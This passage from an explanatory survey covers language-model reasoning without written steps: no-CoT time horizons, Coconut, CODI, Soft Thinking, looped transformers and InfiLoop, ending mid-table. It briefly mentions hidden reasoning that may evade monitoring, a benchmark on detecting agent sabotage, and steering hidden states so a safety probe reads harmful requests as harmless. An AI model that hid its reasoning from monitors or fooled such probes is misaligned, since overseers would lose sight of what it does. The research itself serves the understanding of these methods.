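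The difference between minutes and steps is especially clear in the results for GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 of the benchmarks. Astra had to answer in the first token of its reply, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. The model's architecture was the same for every benchmark, but its horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage from an AI agent's actions. This range includes only the benchmarks where Astra's scores varied enough to fit a curve.

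Some of its gains over GPT-5.5 were very large:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

With 500 filler numbers after each question, the model's score on competition mathematics rose by another 12 points. Better pretraining may explain part of the general trend, since Pachocki and colleagues found that models that predict text more accurately also reason better without writing out their steps.

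Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, which left too few difficult tasks to estimate its horizon well. A direct fit to the one-token benchmarks gave two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks Astra had mastered gave nine minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. Ward and colleagues' trend had projected about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

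A reader commenting on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* objected to the imaginary benchmarks, because Astra might well solve some tasks that take people more than two hours. The reader preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, since its success rate doesn't follow an S-shaped curve, but that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes. The fitted curve (*H* = 18.7 minutes, *b* = 0.55) supports the objection. It predicts that Astra fails a fifth of tasks that take people 90 seconds and solves about a fifth of those that take nearly four hours, so a single number can't describe its ability very well.

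Separate tests by the AI Security Institute found similar results in mathematics. Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such students about six minutes.

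## Feeding hidden states back as thoughts: Coconut

Written reasoning gets around the depth limit of a single forward pass because each new token starts another pass. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues developed at Meta and published in December 2024, gets the extra passes without decoding tokens, by feeding the last hidden state back in as the next input. With six of these continuous thoughts, GPT-2 runs through its 12 layers seven times before it answers, so its chain of computation can be up to 84 layers deep. Whether a trained model uses that depth to reason depends heavily on the task.

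### Replacing written steps one stage at a time

An ordinary language model has only ever received token embeddings as input, so it has to learn what to do with a hidden state. Nobody knows what a good continuous thought looks like, so there is no correct vector to train toward. Hao and colleagues get around this with a curriculum that begins with written solutions and removes their steps from the front. At stage *k*, continuous thoughts replace the first *k* written steps, with two thoughts per step for arithmetic and one for logic. For Natalia's problem, the training examples would be:

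| Stage | After the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 ÷ 2 = 24, then 48 + 24 = 72, then the answer, 72 |
| 1 | Two thoughts, then 48 + 24 = 72, then the answer, 72 |
| 2 | Four thoughts, then the answer, 72 |

At every stage, the loss depends only on the text that is left:

loss = −log *p*(remaining steps and answer | question, thoughts)

This formula doesn't require the thoughts to represent 24. At stage 1, however, the model has to write 48 + 24 = 72 immediately after them, which is easier if it has already worked out the 24. Zou and colleagues describe this as compressing the written steps into a hidden state. Hao and colleagues, more carefully, point out that the thoughts only have to help predict what comes next, so the model can drop anything the rest of the solution doesn't need, or reach 72 by another route.

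The correction for a wrong answer passes back through all the thoughts, as it does through MuZero's five-step chains. This makes training slow. An example with six thoughts takes seven sequential passes, whereas the model can process all the tokens of a written solution in one.

The model also needs a rule for when to stop producing thoughts. Hao and colleagues tried both a small classifier that decides after each thought whether to stop and a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they fixed the number at six.

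### Results on arithmetic and logic

All the original experiments used GPT-2, which was already five years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Besides the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, Hao and colleagues used two logic tests with invented words, ProntoQA and ProsQA. For example, if every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket and Rex is a dax, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? ProsQA is harder because many of its statements lead to dead ends.

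Hao and colleagues also trained several versions of Coconut with parts of the method removed. One replaces each thought with the same learned "pause" token, which gives the model the extra positions without feeding back any hidden state.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
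| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Curriculum with no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

Coconut scored lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, but it used about 8 tokens and thoughts per problem instead of 25. Its best-known success is on ProsQA, where it beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. However, a GPT-2 trained with the same curriculum to gradually skip its written steps, with no continuous thoughts in their place, gained 18 of those points.

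GSM8K gives better evidence that the thoughts themselves help, because feeding back the hidden state added 10 points over pause tokens. Hao and colleagues suggest that the logic tasks don't need the extra computation. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) later repeated the main experiments in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* and got almost the same scores for Coconut, 34.2% on GSM8K and 96.3% on ProsQA.

### Training toward one hidden state: CODI

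Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed Coconut's weakness in arithmetic on the curriculum, because a model can forget at one stage what it learned at an earlier one. Their method has no stages. The same model trains on two tasks at once. As the teacher, it learns to write out the solution. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts instead. Both then continue with the words "The answer is:", and training compares their hidden states at the colon, in every one of the *M* layers:

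distance = (1/*M*) Σ |*h*(teacher) − *h*(student)|

Training reduces this distance by changing only the student's state. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because the model gives its answer right after it, so the teacher's hidden state there should already reflect everything useful in the written steps. The full loss adds this distance to the usual losses for the teacher's text and the student's answer.

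The written solutions leave out their last step. If the teacher could see 48 + 24 = 72, its state at the colon could copy the 72, and the student would learn nothing about how to get there. When Shen and colleagues put the last step back, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Removing the distance loss instead lowered it to 24.5%. The student also needs practice at writing solutions. With a separate teacher, a student that never wrote any reached 27.1%, compared with 42.2% for one that did.

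With GPT-2, CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GSM8K, scoring 43.7% against 44.1%. With the larger Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 55.6%, six points below written reasoning but far above the 30.9% for answering directly. It was 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning when the written steps were bare equations, and 5.9 times as fast when they were full sentences.

The thoughts still have no targets of their own. Shen and colleagues note that a correction has to travel back through at least six passes to reach the first thought, which could make longer chains hard to train.

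### Mixing tokens instead of choosing one

Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, needs no training. At each step, the model computes the usual probability *pᵢ* for every token, but its next input is the weighted average of all their embeddings:

*s* = Σ *pᵢeᵢ*

If the model gives 24 a probability of 0.9 and 25 a probability of 0.1, the next input is 0.9 times the embedding of 24 plus 0.1 times the embedding of 25. In principle, this keeps the second candidate available.

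In practice, one token usually has nearly all the weight in the mixture. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, examined Soft Thinking in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The average uncertainty in the mixtures was 0.18 nats, about the same as a mixture of 96% one token and 4% another. Every 50 steps, the researchers ran the model with the mixture and again with only its top token. The hidden states were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When the weight was more evenly split, the candidates were often punctuation marks or prepositions. Soft Thinking in this model was therefore close to ordinary written reasoning.

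Later versions add reinforcement learning, which samples several attempts at a problem and makes the successful ones more likely. Plain Soft Thinking gives the same chain every time, so a method called SofT-GRPO makes the attempts differ by adding random noise to the token scores before mixing.

Soft Latent Thinking, from Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, also drops the vocabulary while the model reasons. Instead of mixing about 150,000 token embeddings, it mixes between 12,000 and 25,000 learned vectors. These start out as the embeddings of tokens that are common in mathematical text, then change during training, so a mixture need not correspond to any combination of words. When a mixture comes close enough to the embedding of the marker that ends reasoning, the model switches to writing its answer. The average scores on five mathematics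 tests were:

| | One attempt | At least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | | |
| Written reasoning | 61.3% | 82.4% |
| SofT-GRPO | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| Soft Latent Thinking | 57.3% | 86.2% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | |
| Written reasoning | 32.6% | 55.3% |
| SofT-GRPO | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Soft Latent Thinking | 26.6% | 60.7% |

All the rows show results after reinforcement learning. Soft Latent Thinking produced more varied attempts, so it was more likely to get a problem right at least once, but each attempt was less reliable. On the first model, its single-attempt score was slightly below that of written reasoning before reinforcement learning (58.1%). The added variety is useful only if something else can pick out the right attempt.

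The chains were also very long by Coconut's standards. The first model used about 6,100 steps per problem, including the written answer, compared with 5,300 for written reasoning. The saving comes from using less computation per step.

### Several branches in one vector

The most ambitious claim about continuous thoughts is that one vector can hold several branches of a search at once, which is called superposition. Hao and colleagues looked for superposition by making Coconut switch back to writing after one or two thoughts and measuring how likely it was to write each concept first. In one ProsQA problem, the most probable concept after one thought was "lempus", with probability 0.33. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", with probability 0.87. "Rorpus" follows from "grimpus", not "lempus", so a model that had already written "lempus" would have been on the wrong branch.

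Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how such a search could run. The task is to decide which of two places can be reached from a starting point by following arrows. Suppose the arrows are A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, E → G and F → H, the search starts at A, and the candidates are G and H. Written reasoning that goes from A to B reaches a dead end at D and has to turn back. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, each thought is instead the sum of the embeddings of every place reached so far, rescaled to length 1:

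*t* = (1/√*N*) Σ *uᵥ*

Here *N* is the number of places reached and *uᵥ* is the embedding of place *v*.

| Thoughts | Places reached | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.00 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, G | 0.41 |

To answer, the model compares how strongly each candidate features in the last thought. G has a weight of 0.41 and H has none.

Two layers are enough for each step. The prompt lists every arrow as a starting place, a destination and a marker. The first layer copies both places into the marker's hidden state. In the second layer, the thought is the query and the starting places are the keys, so attention goes to every arrow that leaves a place already in the thought. The layer adds those arrows' destinations to the sum. A small network then deletes anything with a very low weight and makes the remaining weights equal. This removes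 small errors at each step, much as choosing a token does, so the growth of noise described by Zou and colleagues need not occur.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a single set of weights can solve every such problem up to a given size. The model needs about as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the number of arrows on the shortest route between the two connected places that are farthest apart. When a model with a fixed number of layers reasons in writing instead, the best known method takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n* places.

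The proof assumes the token embeddings are all perpendicular, so the vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues expect nearly perpendicular embeddings to work in practice, which would need far fewer dimensions. But each place's weight shrinks as the search spreads, falling to 0.01 once the search has reached 10,000 places, which would make it harder to distinguish from noise.

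The proof compares continuous thoughts with the best known written method, so it does not establish that written reasoning must be slower. Zhu and colleagues leave it to future work to show that no faster written method exists. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) examines whether training does so on the same task.

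Zhu and colleagues found that training produced something similar. Their two-layer model, trained from scratch on ProsQA problems of three or four steps, solved nearly all of them. A two-layer model with written reasoning solved about 75%, and a 12-layer one solved 83%. At the first step, the latent model gave arrows from reachable places an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the others. It also favoured the correct route, perhaps because it was trained only on correct routes. But a version trained on randomly chosen places at the right distance also solved nearly all the problems and searched in much the same way.

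### Answers that survive damage to the thoughts

The theory and the two-layer model show what continuous thoughts can do. Researchers can test whether a pretrained model uses these thoughts by removing or replacing them and seeing whether the answers change.

Coconut's latent thoughts add little accuracy on ProsQA. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut and got 99.0% with six thoughts and 96.6% with only the question. They also multiplied the hidden states by the vocabulary matrix to see which concept scored highest at each step. The final answer already scored highest before the first thought. In a model with written reasoning, the correct next step scored highest at first, and the final answer overtook it only at the end.

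Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found an even smaller effect in their own Coconut model, from 98.0% to 97.8%. They then transplanted hidden states between questions. They ran the model on one question and saved its hidden states, then inserted some of them into a run on a different question. If the inserted states matter, the output should move back toward the first answer. They measured this as

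recovery = 1 − *D*(with transplant)/*D*(without transplant)

where *D* is the difference between the model's output probabilities and those for the first question. A recovery of 1 means that the transplant fully restored the original output. On ProsQA, transplanting the thoughts recovered nothing, while transplanting hidden states from the question recovered a lot. The thoughts also barely changed from one step to the next. GPT-2 had apparently learned to find the answer within its first pass, which explains why the curriculum worked so well without thoughts.

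Aswal and colleagues repeated the kind of test done with Alex's problem on a model that uses pause tokens and feeds no hidden states back. They found the same shift toward concepts on the correct route, so the shift in Alex's problem can't show that feeding back hidden states produces a search.

Zhang and colleagues tested four larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, by swapping the reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Written reasoning from another question cut the models' accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%, while continuous thoughts from another question lowered no model's accuracy by more than 3.4 points. The swapped thoughts changed 8–23% of the answers, but about as often for the better as for the worse.

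In a second test, the researchers shifted hidden states so that a probe would classify a harmful request as harmless. In Llama 3 8B, this changed the response as intended 50% of the time when they altered the written reasoning and 5% of the time when they altered the thoughts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 12% and 10%.

These results are weaker than they look, because Zhang and colleagues trained the models' thoughts only on ProntoQA. That training never required the thoughts to help with general knowledge or harmful requests, so it isn't surprising that they didn't. The comparison is also rather unequal, because written reasoning about the wrong question is openly misleading.

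Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages models to exploit accidental patterns in the training data. They trained Llama 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which the right answer was C 75% of the time. The model then chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, compared with about 30% after balanced training. In another experiment, they took questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, and added passages that hinted at the right answer. The trained model scored almost 100% with the hints, 13% without them, and close to zero when the hints favoured a wrong answer.

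But the experiment had no matching model trained to reason in writing on the same altered data, and such a model might have picked up the same habits. The model's reliance on the hints did rise sharply after the first round of training, when continuous thoughts replaced the first written steps, but by then it had also seen the hints more often.

### Thoughts as extra room to compute

Like the filler numbers in Greenblatt's tests, a thought could help just by adding a position, even if its content were meaningless. This benefit is small for GPT-2 on GSM8K. In the original experiments, adding pause tokens to the curriculum raised accuracy from 21.6% to 24.1%. When Aswal and colleagues removed the pause tokens from their own pause-token model, its accuracy fell from 26.4% to 21.4%.

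*The Weight of Silence* reports a similar test in chess with Qwen3-14B, a much larger model. The researcher first trained it to write a five-section analysis before choosing a move, and used a curriculum like Coconut's to replace the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. The researcher then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding legal moves and giving larger rewards for better ones. In the main evaluation, reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. A model that wrote out all five sections and also had reinforcement learning reached 52%.

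The researcher then altered the thoughts in five ways on the same 100 positions, both before and after reinforcement learning. The final model's baseline was slightly lower in the rerun.

| Thoughts | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| Replaced with one fixed average vector | 48% | 58% |
| Replaced with random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
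| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Removed, with padding in their place | 39% | 53% |
| Replaced with zeros | 1% | 9% |

The content of the thoughts made no measurable difference. Thoughts from different boards were also almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Removing the thoughts made the model slightly worse, which a larger test on 1,000 positions confirmed for the final model. Replacing them with zeros probably caused a collapse because a vector of zeros is so unlike any normal input that it disrupts the rest of the computation. Lost information can't explain the collapse, since removing the thoughts loses just as much.

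The paper concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights rather than its use of the thoughts. That is reasonable for this model, but the experiment is weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general. After its four thoughts, the model still wrote three sections of analysis, so it had plenty of text to work from. When the curriculum replaced a third section, the share of moves that were legal dropped to 19%, and the researcher stopped the curriculum. At every stage, the model chose the best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as if it had picked legal moves at random. Each version also comes from a single training run.

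### Thoughts that carry a result

Arithmetic gives a different picture. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts on GSM8K, accuracy fell much further than on ProsQA:

| | With thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Part of Coconut's drop is probably an artefact. Without its thoughts, it scored 7.7%, worse than a GPT-2 trained to answer directly (16.5%), so suddenly removing them must have disrupted it in other ways. A fairer comparison is with models trained without hidden states fed back, which puts the benefit of feeding them back at about 10 points.

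Removing the thoughts can also mislead in the opposite direction. One Coconut variant, whose training kept returning to other stages of the curriculum, improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without its thoughts, but it may have gone back to writing out the steps.

The transplants are more convincing because they leave every position filled. In both Coconut and CODI, inserting all the thoughts from one arithmetic problem into a run on another moved the output toward the first problem's answer more than inserting hidden states from the question did. So the thoughts contain information about the particular problem, and the model uses it to answer. Inserting a single thought had only a small effect.

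The content of that information is less certain. Shen and colleagues multiplied CODI's thoughts by the vocabulary matrix and looked for the written solution's intermediate results among the five highest-scoring tokens. In Natalia's problem, the intermediate result would be 24. Among the problems that CODI answered correctly, they found the intermediate result in 97.1% of those with one, and valid results in 75.0% of those with three.

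But Aswal and colleagues found correct intermediate results even more often in the pause-token model, which is much worse at arithmetic. A number can be readable in a hidden state without the model using it there. The decisive test would be to change the 24 inside a thought to 20 and see whether the answer becomes 68, as it would with written reasoning. The transplants replace whole thoughts, so they can't distinguish an intermediate result from a final answer the model has already reached.

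On logic problems, the clearest evidence comes from very small models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models of different depths from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens:

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

In the two shallowest models, the thoughts favoured the correct next step but still gave some probability to its alternatives, as superposition would require. The deeper models showed signs of taking shortcuts. The obvious explanation is that a two-layer model can't complete a four-step search in a single pass, so it has to use its thoughts, while a 12-layer model can solve the problem in other ways. But the scores without thoughts exaggerate the difference. Guessing between the two candidates would score 50%, so the model that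 scored 13.8% must often have named neither.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think that pretraining also works against superposition, because it teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers. When they gave the pretrained Qwen2-1.5B an equal mixture of several tokens, the uncertainty in its predictions collapsed in the final layers, but it stayed high when the model had random weights. But pretraining on text can't be the only cause, since a small model that first learned to write out its solutions still kept several alternatives in its later thoughts.

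### Small models and weak training

ProsQA may have been the wrong test for continuous thoughts. If GPT-2 can solve the problems in one pass, training doesn't push it to rely on continuous thoughts, and the fact that it performs as well without them shows only that the problems were too short. The results for models of different depths support this explanation.

If Coconut still works after its thoughts are removed, that also doesn't prove the thoughts do nothing when present, because a network can have more than one way to reach an answer. Aswal and colleagues amplified the directions within each thought to which the output was most sensitive. Even on ProsQA, this changed significantly more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. But the amplification had to be large, so the thoughts may have little influence in a normal run.

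Better training helps. CODI uses the same kind of thoughts as Coconut and the same number, six, yet with GPT-2 it scores almost 10 points higher on GSM8K. Six continuous thoughts can therefore support a higher score than Coconut reached. Stronger supervision can make a model depend more on its thoughts, but Aswal and colleagues point out that this dependence wouldn't show that the thoughts follow the steps of the written solution.

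The argument from size is harder to judge. *The Weight of Silence* describes Switch, a system built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B that alternates between writing text and continuous thoughts. It scored 89.2% on GSM8K and 79.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On problems that Switch had solved with the help of latent steps, replacing the hidden states with random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy by 9.5 points, and skipping the latent steps reduced it by 19. This suggests that both the content of the hidden states and the extra computation mattered. But the true effect may be smaller, because Switch had already solved every problem in the test and any disturbance could only lower its score.

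The chess model shows that size alone doesn't make a model use its thoughts. A larger model can also do more in a single pass, so a fair test needs longer problems. Hao and colleagues propose making latent reasoning part of pretraining. Coconut and CODI instead add it to models that have already done nearly all their training by predicting text.

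## Repeating the same layers: looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times at the same position before it produces a token, with each pass starting from the previous pass's output. Coconut instead adds a new position for each thought. The repeated layers are the learned step *F*, so *r* loops make a latent chain of *r* steps that ends at each token. Looping goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a form of it.

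### Huginn: eight layers that act as 132

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two input layers turn the text into vectors, *e*. A core of four layers, *R*, then runs *r* times. Two output layers, *C*, turn the final state into probabilities for the next token:

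- *s*₀ = random numbers
- *sᵢ* = *R*(*e*, *sᵢ*₋₁), for each loop *i* from 1 to *r*
- *p* = *C*(*sᵣ*)

With 32 loops, the computation runs through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in one forward pass.

The core receives *e* again in every loop, so information about the question remains available as it reduces errors. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps and needs the data at each one. The random starting state makes the core more likely to reach a result that depends on the text and not on where the loop began.

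During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, with an average of about 32. Most draws were below the average and a few were far above it. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops. Because the model was trained with many loop counts, users can choose how many to run at test time.

On two multiple-choice science tests, where guessing scores 25%, most of the benefit came from the first eight loops:

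| Loops | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (simple science facts) | 47.1% | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.9% | 57.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% | 69.9% |

Harder problems and longer prompts benefited from more loops. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to 34.8% with 32. On the harder part of ARC, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only after about 32 loops when it contained 25 or more examples.

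Huginn wrote out its solutions in that GSM8K test, so the loops helped it choose each token but did not replace the written steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested whether loops could replace them. When Huginn was prompted to answer directly, extra loops did not bring its accuracy close to what it achieved when it wrote out the steps. The paper also found little evidence of an orderly chain of intermediate results in the hidden states, although it doesn't rule one out.

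### How many loops a model can take

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. They loop the whole stack of layers and can predict a token after every loop. A small extra network estimates whether another loop is worth running. With four loops, the two models matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most tests.

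Training began with eight loops, but the loss kept spiking, and the researchers cut the number to four. They later ran the finished models for up to eight loops:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1.4B base model | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| OlympiadBench, 2.6B reasoning model | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 57.6% | 39.3% |

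Going past the trained depth lowered the MMLU score by three points but almost halved the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The reasoning model writes long solutions, so slightly worse choices at each token may add up, as in the *pᵏ* model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the same problems fell only from 71.6% to 66.8%.

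Huginn still worked at 64 loops, perhaps because its training had included a wide range of loop counts. *SanSi* (2026) found that a looped decision-making model had the same limit as Ouro. A version trained with eight loops fell from 72.0% to 70.1% when it ran for 16. On problems that needed more steps than any in training, 16 loops did no better than eight, so the extra loops did not let the model follow longer chains.

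Too many loops can also ruin training. In *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a six-layer model learned less well with nine loops than with six. With 12 loops, it soon stopped improving while its hidden states kept growing. Enlarging the hidden states slightly in each loop is enough to cause this, just as errors grow when *L* is a little above 1. Fu and colleagues then gave every layer, not just the first, access to the previous loop's output, and the model trained stably with 12 loops.

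Huginn's first two training runs failed in other ways. In one, each loop made the tokens' hidden states more alike, until they were all the same. In the other, the core learned not to use the state from the previous loop, so the model had no latent chain and predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

A model trained without loops tolerates very little repetition of its layers. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) describes repeating layers in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. Extending the repeated block beyond four middle layers made the results worse. Repeating all 28 raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, to about 630,000. The paper's explanation is that a few middle layers shrink differences between states, while the full stack amplifies them.

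### What a loop is worth

Running a block of layers four times takes about as much computation as running four different blocks, but it adds no parameters. A fair comparison for a looped model is therefore a larger ordinary model that takes the same amount of computation to train. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Loop the Loopies!* that, for the larger Ouro model, this would be an ordinary model with about 10.4 billion parameters. Their figure for Huginn, 112 billion, is too high because it counts all of Huginn's parameters 32 times, when only the 1.5 billion in the core repeat. Geiping and colleagues estimate that Huginn took about as much computation to train as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

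To measure the value of a loop, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models. They calculate how large an ordinary model would have to be to predict text equally well after training on the same amount of data:

effective parameters = *N*(used once) + *r*ᵠ × *N*(looped)

A φ of 0 would mean that repeating a block adds nothing, and a φ of 1 would mean that running it four times is as good as having four different blocks. The measured value was 0.46, so looping a block four times is equivalent to making it 1.9 times as large, and looping it eight times is equivalent to making it 2.6 times as large. For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

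The value of φ depends on the design. Giving the model several parallel streams of hidden states between loops raised it to 0.65. Passing corrections back through only the last few loops, as in Huginn, lowered it to 0.38. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) proposes a formula in which the benefit of looping approaches a ceiling as the number of loops increases.

These studies measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, which depends partly on knowing facts, and looping doesn't help a model store more of them. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both memorised about two bits per parameter. Looping does help with combining what a model knows. In one of their tests, small models had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, without writing any steps:

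| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 7.5% |
| 12 different layers, run once | 34.8% |
| 2 layers, run six times | 78.0% |

The last two models run the same number of layers. Repeating the layers also solves the problem in the Lennon and Ono example, because the layers that store the second fact run again after the model has identified Lennon.

Loopie, built by Gao and colleagues, applies looping on a larger scale. It has 20 billion parameters but uses about 2 billion for each token. Each layer runs twice before the next one starts, whereas Ouro runs the whole stack and then repeats it. The researchers stopped at two loops because the benefit of more loops fell quickly compared with that of more layers.

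In a comparison with equal training time, Loopie overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. However, Loopie did roughly 42% more calculation in that time. It had fewer layers to store, so it could process larger batches and use the hardware more efficiently. Looping can therefore improve results in practice, even though a repeated layer helps less than a new one.

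Loops also make a model slower to run, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop normally needs its own stored keys and values for attention. Ouro avoids most of this extra memory use by keeping only the last loop's keys and values while writing its answer. With this change, its GSM8K score stayed at 78.9%.

### Latent overthinking

Puzzles make it easier to see why extra loops do harm, because every part of an intermediate answer is either right or wrong. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, studied TRM, a model with 7 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a hidden state. They used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles where an answer counts only if all 81 cells are right. They decoded the state after each update to see the current board, but the model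 continued from the hidden state, not the decoded board.

TRM solved 62.2% of the puzzles after running through 468 layers, but only 58.1% after 1,872. In the second half of the run, a fifth of the cells it had already filled correctly became wrong at least once. It also lost about a fifth of its completed solutions within 36 updates of finding them. Li and colleagues call this latent overthinking.

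The researchers argue that this happens because each update replaces the state completely. If *zₜ* is the block's output at update *t*, the next update starts from *zₜ* alone, so it can't recover any information that *zₜ* has lost. TRM was also very sensitive to small errors. When the researchers changed its state by one part in 10,000, the difference grew to about the size of the state within 12 updates. It more than doubled at each update on average, which corresponds to an *L* of about 2.2.

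### Keeping earlier states: InfiLoop

InfiLoop, the repair proposed by Li and colleagues, moves the state only part of the way toward each new output:

*hₜ* = *hₜ*₋₁ + *γₜ*(*zₜ* − *hₜ*₋₁)

The step size *γₜ* lies between 0 and 1. To set it, the model gives each output a weight *wₜ*, using a learned vector that scores the output's content. It compares this with *D*, a running total of earlier weights in which older ones count for less:

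*γₜ* = *wₜ*/(*βDₜ*₋₁ + *wₜ*), where *Dₜ* = *βDₜ*₋₁ + *wₜ*

In the trained model, *β* was about 0.44. If all earlier outputs had a weight of 1, *D* would settle at about 1.79. A new output with a weight of 0.5 would then move the state 39% of the way toward that output, one with a weight of 1 would move it 56%, and one with a weight of 8 would move it 91%. The state is a weighted average of the outputs so far, but the model needs to store only the average and the total, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops.

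The trained model used its step size in much this way. The average step was about 0.40 while the model was still searching for a solution, rose to 0.91 at the update that completed the puzzle, and then fell to 0.56. The scoring vector received no labels showing which boards were correct, yet correct boards scored much higher than boards with many errors.

Partial steps alone would not stop every error. With a step of 0.4, an error that the block multiplies by 2.2 still grows by a factor of 0.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 1.48 per update. If the block also reverses the error's direction, the factor becomes 0.6 − 0.88 = −0.28, and the error shrinks with each update. Partial steps therefore damp oscillations better than steady drift. When Li and colleagues trained a version that gave all outputs the same weight, it solved 84.1% of the puzzles, compared with 90.9% for the full model at the same depth.

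InfiLoop kept every solution it found for at least 36 more updates, even when the researchers disturbed its state by up to 30%. The table compares its main results with those of three other small models. HRM is an earlier model similar to TRM, and FPRM also damps its updates but doesn't score them. In the ARC tests, a model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and gets two attempts.

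| | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
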